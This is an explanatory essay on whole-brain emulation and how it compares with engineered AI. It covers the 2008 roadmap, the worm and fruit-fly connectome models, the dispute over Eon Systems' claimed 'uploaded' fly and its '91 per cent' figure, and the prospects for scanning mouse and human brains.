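# Whole-brain emulation compared with engineered AI: feasibility and social consequences

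## What a brain emulation is and how it differs from engineered AI

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of running a mind on a computer. Engineers would scan one particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a software model that behaves as that brain would have behaved. Many people call this uploading. Nobody has yet done it for a human or any other mammal. Engineered AI is software that people write, or train on data, without using a particular brain as the template. Language models such as ChatGPT are today's main example.

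In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson likened AI research to rewriting an old program from scratch for a new machine, and uploading to porting it. Programmers who rewrite a program must work out what it does and how. Those who port it translate it piece by piece and need to know only the language of the original, so they can port an accounting package without knowing any accounting.

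The "language" in this comparison is the behaviour of the brain's small parts. Hanson supposed that scientists would learn to identify units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, and to predict how each unit's state changes as other units act on it, while they still knew little about the brain's larger organisation. They would then take a real brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and simulate all the units together in a program. If each unit was modelled well enough, the program should respond to inputs as the original brain did. Hanson expected such models to exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and brain states survive small disturbances, but he added that they might be hard to find.

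A similar approach has worked for a computer chip. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how a group called Visual6502 copied the MOS 6507, the processor of an early Atari games console. The group dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a light microscope and traced its 3,510 transistors and the wires between them, partly by algorithm and partly by hand. A simulator built on that map calculates the voltage on every wire and runs the old games. The chip is a favorable example for Hanson's argument, though, because engineers already knew what a transistor does, while knowledge of what neurons do is much less complete.

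### Neurons, synapses and wiring

A neuron is a cell that passes on electrical signals. It collects input from other neurons, and when its voltage crosses a threshold it fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels down its output fibre. The spike ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in strength, and experience changes their strength. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, gives neuron counts of about 300 for the worm *C. elegans*, 140,000 for an adult fruit fly and 86 billion for a human.

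A connectome alone is not enough to run a simulation, because it leaves out how each neuron responds to the signals it receives. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung proposed adding a "parts list". Scientists would model each type of neuron once and assume that the model holds for every neuron of that type, much as engineers assume that all resistors behave alike. He faulted Blue Brain, a project to model rodent cortex, for having realistic model neurons but no connectome of the cortex to show how to wire them together.

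### Emulation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, established much of the vocabulary. In the report, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes at a chosen level of detail.

They give the distinction a mathematical form. Let a system have a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and let it produce outputs O by a rule g:

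x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The outputs then agree because the inner steps agree, not because G corrects the result at the end. Applied strictly, this definition is too demanding for a brain, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such an emulation would follow a course that the original might have taken.

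Suppose a developer trains a language model on a woman's diary, and somebody asks it about a childhood holiday the diary never mentions. The model has learned her phrasing and opinions, so it invents a plausible holiday. An emulation of her brain would recall the holiday if the scan had captured the memory, and would otherwise report that the memory was missing. A faithful emulation would also misremember whatever she misremembered. A developer could train the language model to indicate when the diary lacks an answer, but it would still have no access to memories she never wrote down. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Schons classes language models as simulations because they reproduce human behaviour without the brain's architecture, and considers them very successful ones.

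The philosophical paper *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* argues that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with its target, while a duplicate has the same relevant measurable properties and runs on the same causal processes. By that standard, a program on an ordinary computer would seem to remain a simulation however detailed it became, since nothing in the chip carries a neuron's voltages. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the relevant steps in the program correspond to steps in the brain. This weaker test is enough for predicting behaviour, but whether it is enough for consciousness is a separate dispute.

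### The minimum that counts

The 2025 report also sets a minimum standard, the "minimal brain emulation". According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model must cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome down to the synapse, distinguish between types of cell and run at the timescale of spikes. Its neurons must be at least point neurons, simplified units without shape that sum their inputs and fire at a threshold. The definition of "whole brain" varies between versions of the report. The November 2025 text requires 90 per cent of the neurons, while the website and the later executive summary, reproduced in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, use a stricter and preferable threshold of 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume.

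The list does not include learning, a body or neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that alter how neurons respond to their input). An emulation whose connections never change could therefore pass, although it would react to events without learning from them. Zanichelli and colleagues say these minimum requirements are necessary but not sufficient for a high-fidelity emulation. In his guide, Schons requires far more of a biologically faithful emulation: connections that grow and disappear, neurons divided into several compartments, interacting neuromodulators, non-neural cells and a virtual body. Emulations would need to come much closer to his list to do human jobs, because workers have to learn.

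### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's report, written after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, remains the reference point for the field. They sort possible models into eleven levels, from abstract modules like those in early AI programs (level 1) to quantum interactions between molecules (level 11). For most levels, they estimate the memory and processing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time, and the year in which a million dollars would buy that processing power. The earlier year in each pair below is based on the price trend for supercomputers, and the later year is based on the trend for ordinary computers.

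| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Forecast year at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons, states of synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Ion channels, voltages and currents within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | The same, plus concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
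| 10 | Single molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

In an informal poll, workshop participants roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6, though two were more hopeful about coarser models and two thought level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. The computing power required varies ten-million-fold between levels 4 and 6. The report's level 5 estimate is 10²² operations per second, based on 10¹⁵ compartments that each need a thousand operations per step and ten thousand steps per second. Level 6 has ten times as many compartments and a hundred chemicals to follow in each. Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that a human-scale model would need about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. Their computing estimate is close to the report's for level 4, so it does not show how much computing power would be needed if level 4 turned out to be too coarse.

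Sandberg and Bostrom's central claim in the 2008 roadmap is that, to emulate a brain, people need a database of its parts and connections and the local rules by which the parts change from moment to moment. They do not need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is, or how the whole brain produces intelligence. In *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (2013), Sandberg described the result as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". But he and Bostrom had written in the 2008 report that researchers would need some understanding of function, both to know which data matter and to test whether the model works.

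### What has to be true, and the doubts

The roadmap lists six scientific and technical assumptions. Brain activity must be computable, or any uncomputable part must not affect behaviour. Scientists must be able to model the parts accurately at the chosen level, and a practical computer must be able to run the result. Simulating the brain and only some of the body must be enough to produce accurate behaviour. The other two assumptions are the claim about knowledge, which the report calls non-organicism, and scale separation. Few of the critics contest computability. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why a simulation of an individual brain could not behave indistinguishably from the original, though this leaves open what resources it would require.

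Scale separation means that a model at some scale can ignore everything finer. For example, an emulator of an old computer can track the bits and ignore the electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation because small eddies alter large ones, so predicting the flow requires computing both. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like a turbulent fluid, and Milinkovic and Aru argued for something close to this in 2026. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes their view that processes from ion channels to brain-wide rhythms are so densely coupled that a change at one scale alters the entire computation.

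Dense coupling does not settle the question, I would think most modellers would reply,

 because a model can include several coupled scales at once. What would defeat emulation is a decisive influence from below every level that a computer can afford. Small influences do sometimes grow: Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron swayed an animal's sensory decision. But noise sways the living brain in the same way, and a copy that diverges from the original no more than the original might have diverged from itself still meets their softer standard.

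In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum disputes the claim that emulation offers a shortcut around understanding the brain. He points out that a connectome omits hormones and neuromodulators, which change what neurons do. In *C. elegans* they can affect every neuron and synapse, and a modulator can silence a whole circuit. If emulation needs that finer detail, people will have to know and record far more, and the shortcut loses its appeal. Hanson replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that every discussion he had seen in three decades assumed that emulation would include detail within neurons and accepted that more detail means a later date. He is right about the roadmap, which counts more than 200 neuromodulators and describes modeling all their interactions as probably crucial. But the roadmap contradicts Mandelbaum's premise that finer detail requires more understanding.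 It states that finer levels generally require less, because basic mechanics is simpler than the function of a brain region, though they require more data and computing power. Even so, somebody has to measure what each of those chemicals does, and that work is far from finished.

Neuroscientists have not agreed on the level of detail an emulation must copy. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them. While 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories are maintained mainly by the pattern of connections and the strengths of synapses, there was no clear consensus on which features or scales are critical. The majority view supports the case for emulation, because both properties could in principle be read from preserved tissue. However, the survey measured opinion, and it covered only memory, which is just part of what a working emulation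 needs.

It is also uncertain whether an emulation would be conscious. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes biological theories, which hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, from functionalist theories, which hold that the right causal organisation is enough. He leans towards functionalism. Mandelbaum worries that uploads without feelings would lack motives and so do nothing. Hanson answers that an emulation by definition behaves as its original did, so an employer could hire it without settling what it feels. They are partly discussing different machines. Hanson's answer holds for a copy that behaves like the original, but Mandelbaum mainly targets a copy of the wiring alone, which might well behave differently.

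### Copying without redesign

Hanson expected that, if the assumptions behind the porting comparison hold, people could read out an upload's state and write it into new hardware. They could then store backups, send a mind over a communication line, run a second copy alongside the first, or run a mind many times faster than a biological brain. Porting is attractive because people don't know how the brain's larger organisation works, but the same ignorance would keep them from changing it much, so uploads would keep human motives and abilities. Hanson allowed for crude alterations, such as the equivalent of drugs, tried repeatedly on copies that all started from the same state. He thought the upload era would end once people learned to modify minds substantially or once human-level AI could compete on cost.

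The other half of Hanson's comparison fits current AI less well. In 1994 he described AI as the problem of designing intelligent systems from scratch, and designers normally understand their designs. Developers of a modern language model write the training program but not the finished model. Schons explains that the model starts with random numbers, called weights, and that an algorithm compares its predictions with real text and adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. Even the people who trained the model largely can't interpret the finished weights, but anyone who has the file can copy it or run it on faster hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) likens scanning a brain to knowing the weights of an artificial network. Being easy to copy and poorly understood therefore no longer distinguishes emulations from engineered AI.

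Engineered AI still differs from an emulation in that developers can redesign it, to a degree. If they dislike how a language model behaves, they can change the data or the training objective and train another. The result may surprise them, so they have much less control than a programmer has over code. An emulation can learn new things, as the original person could, but its starting point came from evolution and one person's life, which nobody can run again with a setting changed.

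## Running the copied nervous systems of a worm and a fly

Hanson's porting argument should apply to any nervous system, so it makes sense to try it first on the smallest one mapped. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after fifteen years of slicing worms, photographing the slices through an electron microscope and tracing neurons from print to print by hand. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions (pores that pass current from one cell to the next), according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Forty years later, no program built on that map behaves as the worm does.

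### Why the worm's map was not enough

An electron microscope can show that one neuron has six synapses onto another, but not how much current those synapses pass or whether they excite or inhibit the second neuron. To find out, a physiologist has to press a glass electrode against the cell, which in the worm means dissecting an immobilised animal and recording from one or a few cells at a time. Modellers have mostly had to guess these values. When Suzuki and colleagues simulated the worm's motor control in 2005, they used machine learning to fill in the values they lacked.

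Even the usual point neuron model fits the worm badly. Biologists think that only a few of the worm's neurons fire spikes. In the others, the voltage rises and falls smoothly, and so does the signal they pass on. White's group also pieced the 1986 map together from five animals, including a larva and a male, so it doesn't describe any single worm. Genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses.

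Much of the worm's signalling bypasses the wiring. Its neurons release more than 300 kinds of neuropeptide, small molecules that can drift to cells with which the sender has no synapse. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head and recorded which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what the connectome would predict, and the team traced the difference to signalling outside the synapses. This is stronger evidence than a list of what the connectome omits, because it shows that the omissions affect how signals travel.

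A modeller could in principle estimate the missing values by adjusting them until the model's activity matches recordings of a living worm, but the existing recordings are partial. Atanas and colleagues (2023) filmed about 150 head neurons in some 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes each, at fewer than two frames a second. No large dataset covers 90 per cent of the worm's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that observing a nervous system is often not enough to determine a model, because many different sets of values can fit the same activity.

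OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, tries to simulate the worm from the bottom up, starting with ion channels, the pores that carry a neuron's currents. Physiologists have recorded from only a few of the worm's channels, so the team borrowed values from related channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl. In the version that Sarma and colleagues described in 2018, signals ran from the neurons to the body but not back, so the neurons could not respond to anything the body encountered. OpenWorm does not yet reproduce the worm's ability to follow chemicals, find a comfortable temperature or learn. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, connects brain, body and surroundings in a loop. Its worm combines simple sensory signals and moves in a realistic zigzag, but this is still a small part of what a living worm does.

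Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict each moment of brain activity from the moments before it, without modelling the biological mechanisms that produce it. The predictions held for up to about 20 seconds. By the standard of the 2008 roadmap, this is a simulation rather than an emulation, and it includes neither the worm's senses nor its behaviour.

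The obstacle to emulating the worm is that modellers lack measurements of what each part of its nervous system does. The worm has only 302 neurons, so neither computing power nor the labour of mapping can be the limit.

### A fly brain built from synapse counts

The fruit fly has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, yet modellers have got further with its wiring. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the cells through electron-microscope images, and people corrected its mistakes. Software also predicted from the images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. These predictions are very useful to modellers because the neurotransmitter usually determines whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours.

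Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier release of this map, with 127,400 neurons, into a running model. Every neuron in it is the same point neuron. It rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45, then drops back to −52 and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds. Between spikes it follows two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / 20 ms

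dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage, and g is the input it has recently received, in millivolts. When an upstream neuron fires, g jumps after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds by an amount w:

w = ± (number of synapses between the two neurons) × 0.275 mV

The sign is plus if the upstream neuron is excitatory and minus if it is inhibitory. As the input fades, the voltage rises towards it and then sinks back to rest. Because the input fades four times faster than the voltage responds, one spike raises the voltage by only about a sixth of the jump in g. A resting neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so a single incoming spike would make it fire only if it arrived through about 160 synapses at once. A neuron therefore usually needs several inputs close together in time.

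Shiu's team fitted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts per synapse. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to roughly 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Everything else came from the map or earlier measurements, and the team did not train the model. To run an experiment, they made chosen sensory neurons fire and recorded which other neurons followed. Simulating one second of fly time took about five minutes on a single processor thread.

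With the real wiring, activating the sugar sensors at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire in every run. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths among the neurons, MN9 fired in 1 of 100 runs. They then compared the model with living flies, in which they used light to switch genetically altered neurons on or off.

| Test | What the model predicted | What happened in flies |
|---|---|---|
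| Ten cell types known to respond to sugar and extend the proboscis | All ten respond, and eight of them activate MN9 | All ten do both |
| Five of those types that a fly needs in order to respond to sugar | Silencing three of them cuts MN9's firing by more than 20 per cent | Silencing any of the five weakens the response |
| 106 cell types, activated one at a time | 11 lift the proboscis and 95 do not | 10 of the 11 did, and so did 4 of the 95 |
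| Six cell types, silenced while the fly tastes water | All six matter | Five of them did |

Some of the predictions were new to biologists. A little-studied group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, responds to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work had suggested that their activity attracts flies. In the model, these neurons inhibited feeding. They weakened the response to dilute sugar but did not stop the response to strong sugar, whereas bitter-sensing neurons stopped both. Living flies behaved the same way.

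Shiu and colleagues also tested the model on the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch neurons connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it, though one would expect both to from the synapse counts alone, and recordings from flies confirmed the prediction. The second group also excites three cells that appear to inhibit the grooming neuron. This test is especially informative because the team had tuned their one constant on feeding, not grooming.

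Activating a cell type named Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis but has no effect in the fly model, probably because Phantom works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. No neuron in the model fires until something drives it, so there is no inhibition for Phantom to remove. The model also missed the role of a cell type named Usnea. When the team disabled a gene that Usnea cells need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if those cells had been silenced. This suggests that Usnea depends on the kind of chemical signal that the worm modellers lacked.

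Shiu's team also assumed that glutamate, the transmitter that about a quarter of the fly's neurons release, always inhibits, although it can also excite. When they reversed that assumption, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the 106-type test rose from 1 to 16 per cent. Raising or lowering the model's one fitted constant by 30 per cent mattered much less, leaving accuracy at 85 per cent or more.

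### What the "91 per cent" measures

Across all their tests, Shiu's team found that 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with experiment. The predictions were about particular neurons and responses, nearly all of them in two circuits, one for feeding and one for grooming. The figure became famous in 2026, when it was mistaken for a measure of how well a computer can copy a fly.

Most of the 164 predictions come from the test of 106 cell types, on which it is easy to score highly. Only 14 of those types lift the proboscis, so a model that always predicted no movement would be right 87 per cent of the time. Shiu's model was right about 101 types, or 95 per cent, but it found only 10 of the 14 that lift the proboscis. The team reported 84 per cent accuracy on the other predictions, which is still remarkable for a model with identical neurons and one fitted number.

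### Filling the gaps by training

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead used training to estimate the missing measurements. They modelled 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detection pathway, tens of thousands of neurons in all. They kept the mapped connections and adjusted the unknown values until the network could detect motion in video. Its neurons' activity then matched recordings from real flies in dozens of experiments, although the team had not trained it on those recordings.

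The method has hundreds of free parameters, while Shiu's has one. It also requires the modeller to know what the circuit is for, which Hanson's porting comparison suggested would be unnecessary. The task is fairly easy to specify for motion detection, but nobody could write it down for much of the brain. The team built the model from a repeating template of the circuit, not from one animal's complete visual system, so it represents fly vision in general.

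### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats, while points of light flicker in a picture of its brain. "We've uploaded a fruit fly," wrote its chief executive, Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, calling it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Two days later the company explained how the fly worked, in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team, which included Shiu, had joined his brain model to an existing model of a fly's body, and the two ran in a loop:

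1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, makes the matching sensory neurons fire.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The software reads a few output neurons and converts their firing into simple commands, such as "go faster" or "turn left".
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds. This changes what the fly touches and tastes, and the loop begins again.

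Most of the output neurons in step 3 are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. A fly has more than a thousand of them. Eon picked a handful whose roles biologists already knew: one for forward speed, two for steering and a few for grooming. It used MN9 for feeding. The team decided by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body, and conceded that such choices can be somewhat arbitrary.

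The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints, which its makers modelled on an X-ray scan of a real fly. It came with controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate how flies walk. When the brain model signals "forward", a controller computes how to move the six legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord, do this. The virtual fly has none of them, because the FlyWire map covers only the brain. Eon also fed in activity from Lappalainen's visual model, which supplied much of the flickering in the video. Eon described this activity as "decorative" because it hardly affected what the fly did.

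The 91 per cent therefore does not measure the virtual fly's accuracy, and Eon's explanation does not compare the virtual fly's behaviour with a real one's. In an announcement republished by Human Progress, Eon's co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, said the earlier brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. The model's score on the 106 cell types was also 95 per cent.

### Is it an upload?

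Neuroscientists objected within days. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, who led the survey on memory described earlier, argued in Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* that the body model produces most of what viewers admire. He argued that the video would look much the same if the brain were replaced with three rules (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk). The makers of NeuroMechFly had already shown similar behaviour without a connectome. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) adds that a body trained to walk can turn even noisy signals into tidy steps and so hide a brain model's mistakes. The foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, also thinks the virtual world may be too simple to ever give the fly a real choice.

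Kenneth Hayworth, a connectomics researcher and long-standing advocate of brain preservation, said in a statement on X that the video was misleading. He thinks the field most lacks a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves electrically and chemically. He expects compiling it to take many years, possibly decades, and doubts that anyone can truthfully claim to have uploaded a fly before it is done.

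Andregg stood by his claim in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept," he said. He spoke of different levels of upload and admitted that nobody yet knows how much biology a good one needs. He also said that he and his colleagues think the fly is conscious "in a limited sense", but he offered no test of this.

Emulation can reasonably be said to come in degrees, as the levels in the 2008 roadmap imply. But Preserving Hope points out that if Eon's fly is a partial upload, then so was Shiu's model in 2024, and so is any model that uses wiring data. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which Shiu co-wrote, sets a more precise minimum standard. His model has spiking point neurons and a detailed connectome, and its 127,400 neurons are 91 per cent of FlyWire's final count, just above the report's threshold of 90 per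 cent. However, it distinguishes between cell types only by whether they excite or inhibit. It is therefore a borderline case of minimal brain emulation, and the body attached to it emulates nothing in the fly's nerve cord. Shiu was more careful than his employer, saying in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

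*The digital sphinx*, a paper from Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington, is a reply to Eon. The group connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body through an artificial neural network. They trained the artificial network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the legs moved more like a real fly's, and the virtual fly walked. Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network attached to the body in the way Eon used might also produce a walking fly.

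Reviewers for the journal eLife liked the demonstration but noted that Brunton's group had not tried a random network or a shuffled worm connectome, so they had not shown that the worm's wiring was irrelevant. Worms crawl by rhythmic bending, and the trained network may have used that rhythm. One reviewer asked how the group would have recognised a meaningless model if they had not set out to build one.

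The comparison with Eon is also inexact, because Eon set the links between brain and body by hand while Brunton's group trained theirs. In Shiu's shuffling test, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 run out of 100, so a fly with a shuffled brain in Eon's loop should hardly ever eat. The wiring therefore probably determines when the virtual fly feeds, though it doesn't affect how the legs move. Eon could check this by running shuffled brains and publishing the results. In March, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had released code for the brain but not for its connection to the body.

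Training can also change the brain model itself. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fly's connectome as the layout of a neural network that controls a simulated body. This may be a good way to design a controller, but because the network was trained to walk, its walking is weak evidence about what the fly's own synapses would have done.

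### A map that reaches the legs

In June 2026 a group that included Rachel Wilson of Harvard published a connectome of a fly's brain together with the previously missing nerve cord. Wilson told The Transmitter that earlier maps were "kind of a brain in a vat". On 3 September the Janelia Research Campus and partners in Cambridge and at Google released the connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Virtual Fly Brain's *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system* (2026) describes it as covering the brain, both optic lobes and the nerve cord, and Janelia puts it at more than 166,000 neurons. Biologists wanted it chiefly to compare the sexes, which differ in courtship and aggression. Modellers can in principle use it to simulate a signal running from the eye to the motor neurons of the leg without a trained controller in between.

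Programmers soon began using it to play video games. Three days after the announcement, Alex Wormuth posted that he was training the connectome to play Doom, a shooting game. According to Gizmodo (2026), each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, the resulting activity operates the controls, and damage to the player activates two dopamine cells as a punishment. A connectome contains no update rules, so the punishment can teach the model something only if the programmer has added them. The next day, Jessica Paquette showed the fly's brain playing Super Mario 64, with Mario jumping around and repeatedly bumping into walls. Others built versions for Minecraft and for Beat Saber, a rhythm game.

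The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the source code behind these demonstrations. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he concludes that most of those he could check do not contain a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber version had said that it was overtrained on one song and could not play others, and it made little use of its visual input. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's own strengths by training. Mineault writes that the connectome is then "beside the point". He regards a full loop through an intact connectome as an unsolved research problem. The new map shows which neurons reach the legs, but like FlyWire it omits the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

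### Tests that would count

A convincing test would measure the model's neural activity as well as the body's behaviour. Carboncopies Foundation proposes starting with the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which one patch is active at a time and moves around the ring as the fly turns. A modeller could turn the virtual fly and see whether the patch follows. Shiu and colleagues mention that an earlier model of this circuit, with similar neurons, reproduced the behaviour, so the test is feasible. Eon's explanation of its fly does not mention a compass.

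Carboncopies would also check whether the model's behaviour changes with its internal state, such as hunger. The present models would fail this test because they have almost no internal state. Eon acknowledges that hunger, mating and recent experience all change how a real fly reacts to the same taste.

Reproducing the effects of perturbation is a stricter test of a model than reproducing ordinary behaviour. An experimenter activates or silences one neuron in a living fly, does the same in the model, and compares the effects on the other neurons. Shiu's team did this for one muscle movement and a few recorded cells. A test of the whole brain would need an "effectome", a table of how strongly each neuron influences each of the others. The wiring map alone cannot provide this table. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* notes that short paths connect almost any two neurons in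 the fly's brain, which might suggest that activity spreads widely. The paper's analysis of the same wiring suggests that activity stays mostly within small groups of neurons, and it concludes that only perturbation experiments can decide. For the worm, Randi's measurements already provide much of such a table, and a faithful worm model should reproduce them.

The hardest test is to reproduce a particular individual. Suppose a biologist trains one fly to avoid a smell, then scans its brain and that of an untrained sister. A model of the trained fly should avoid the smell, and a model of its sister should not. No fly model has passed such a test. Eon's fly combines one female's brain with a general model of fly vision and another animal's body, and it cannot form long-term memories. This may hardly matter for an insect, but anyone who hopes to survive as an emulation, or to hire a copy of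 a particular worker, needs a model that reproduces the individual.

So far the fly supports about half of Hanson's porting argument. Shiu's team did not know what the Ir94e neurons were for, and a model built from synapse counts predicted their function correctly, which is copying without understanding on a small scale. But the team needed to know what glutamate does to a fly neuron, and the model failed where they guessed wrong about the parts. People also had to understand some of the larger organisation to use and test the model, such as which neurons detect sugar and which one lifts the proboscis. The games suggest that a copy is hard to improve without understanding it. Anyone could download the male fly's connectome and have a copy running within days, but nobody knew which synapses to change to make it good at Super Mario. Programmers who wanted better play attached a network they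 could train, or trained the connectome until it was no longer the fly's.

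## What it would take to scan and model a human brain

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's and fills about 30 million times the volume, but the steps for copying it are the same. Technicians preserve the brain, slice or swell it, photograph it, trace the neurons through the images, work out how each neuron and synapse behaves, fit a model and test it. The early steps mostly require money and machines, but the later ones require measurements that neuroscientists have not yet made for any animal.

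### Preserving, slicing and swelling

Nobody survives this kind of scan, because technicians pump chemicals through the blood vessels to fix the tissue in place, then remove the brain and cut it up.

To follow the brain's wiring, a scanner needs voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, of 10 to 20 nanometres. The thinnest axons (the neurons' output fibres) are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres.

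Electron microscopes have enough resolution, but for large volumes technicians must usually cut the tissue into slices about 30 nanometres thick. A human brain is about 93 millimetres high, so it would yield about three million slices. Technicians would first divide the brain into slabs. Slabs a millimetre thick have worked well so far, but the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* warns that smooth cuts become harder as brains get bigger. Losing a slice also interrupts every fibre that ran through it.

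Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Technicians soak it in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly. After a 16-fold expansion, a 20-nanometre detail measures 320 nanometres, which is large enough to see with a light microscope. Schons calculates that a human brain expanded 24-fold would fill 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes, so technicians would have to expand it in small blocks.

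X-rays penetrate much thicker samples. A collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to image a whole human brain with them and has reached one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, a brain would take a little over two years. But its voxels are 300 nanometres wide, which is fine enough to show where cells lie and where long fibres run but too coarse to show synapses. Other researchers have resolved single synapses with X-rays, though only in small samples.

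### A cubic millimetre of mouse

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons in roughly 500 cubic millimetres. The largest piece anyone has mapped densely, synapses included, is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2 per cent of the brain. The MICrONS consortium published this map in 2025. The piece contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. While the mouse was alive, the team also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex, over 14 sessions of 80 minutes each. The project cost about $100 million.

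The next projects aim to map volumes ten times larger. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a five-year, $150 million programme to develop tools for mapping connections across whole brains. A Harvard-led group set out to map 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Changes in NIH funding in early 2025 seem to have disrupted that project, but its technical work appears to be continuing without the money. The Allen Institute in Seattle is leading an effort to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of a loop that links the cortex to deeper structures. Ten cubic millimetres is about 2 per cent of a mouse brain.

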